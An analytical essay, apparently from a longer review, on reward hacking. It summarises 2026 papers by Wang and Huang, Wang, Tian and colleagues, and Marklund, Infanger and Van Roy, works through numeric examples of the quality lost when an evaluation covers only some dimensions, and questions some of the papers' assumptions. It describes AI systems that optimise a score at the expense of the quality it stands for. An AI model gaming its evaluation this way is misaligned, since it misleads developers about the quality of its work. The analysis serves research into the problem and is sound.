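Some researchers argue that reward hacking, meaning high scores without the intended quality, would persist even with unlimited data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to compressing complex human goals into a simple score and then strongly optimising that score. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) formalises the argument.

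In one model, quality has N dimensions, an evaluation covers only K of them, and the system has limited effort to divide among all N. The system responds partly to the evaluation and partly to the developer's true goals. Its weight on an evaluated dimension is λr + (1 − λ)w, where r is the dimension's weight in the evaluation, w is its true weight and λ is the evaluation's influence. An unevaluated dimension gets only (1 − λ)w.

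For example, suppose accuracy and clarity matter equally, the evaluation covers only accuracy, and quality on each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it. With w = r = 1 and λ = 0.5, the system gives accuracy a weight of 1 and clarity a weight of 0.5. It spends 80% of its effort on accuracy and 20% on clarity, when the best split is 50–50. Total quality is about 5% below the best possible. With λ = 0.9, the loss is about 23%. Wang and Huang prove that some loss of this kind always occurs under their assumptions, but the 5% case shows that an unavoidable distortion need not mean high regret.

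The most questionable assumption is that a score with few dimensions must leave out some dimensions of quality. Wang and Huang apply this even to a single overall score, which they count as covering one dimension. But in their own model, the developer's goal is also a single number, the weighted sum of all the dimensions. An evaluator that reported that number would give every dimension its correct weight and cause no distortion. Wahi likewise points out that a single score can preserve the right ranking. The argument therefore holds only if the evaluation ignores or misweights something that matters, which is often true but doesn't follow from the score having few dimensions.

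Wang and Huang also argue that hacking gets worse without limit as a system gains tools, because possible interactions multiply faster than anyone can evaluate them. If every pair of T tools interacts, quality has at least T + T(T − 1)/2 dimensions. Developers who can evaluate five dimensions per tool would cover 50 of 55 dimensions with 10 tools, but only 500 of 5,050 with 100.

However, the loss doesn't always grow as coverage falls, contrary to what the proof assumes. With the same square-root formula, equal weights and λ = 0.5, the loss is 1.1% with 10 tools, 3.5% with 100 and 0.5% with 1,000. When the evaluation covers almost nothing, nearly all the effort goes to unevaluated dimensions, and the system still divides that effort among them according to the true goals.

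Wang and Huang acknowledge that their result doesn't apply if the evaluation covers every dimension, as formal verification sometimes can. They also note that the distortion shrinks when effort on an evaluated dimension improves others, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent.

The harm a wrong objective does also depends on the system's capabilities. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed, misspecified objective causes a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. They describe most known cases of reward hacking as benign. In their model, limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.
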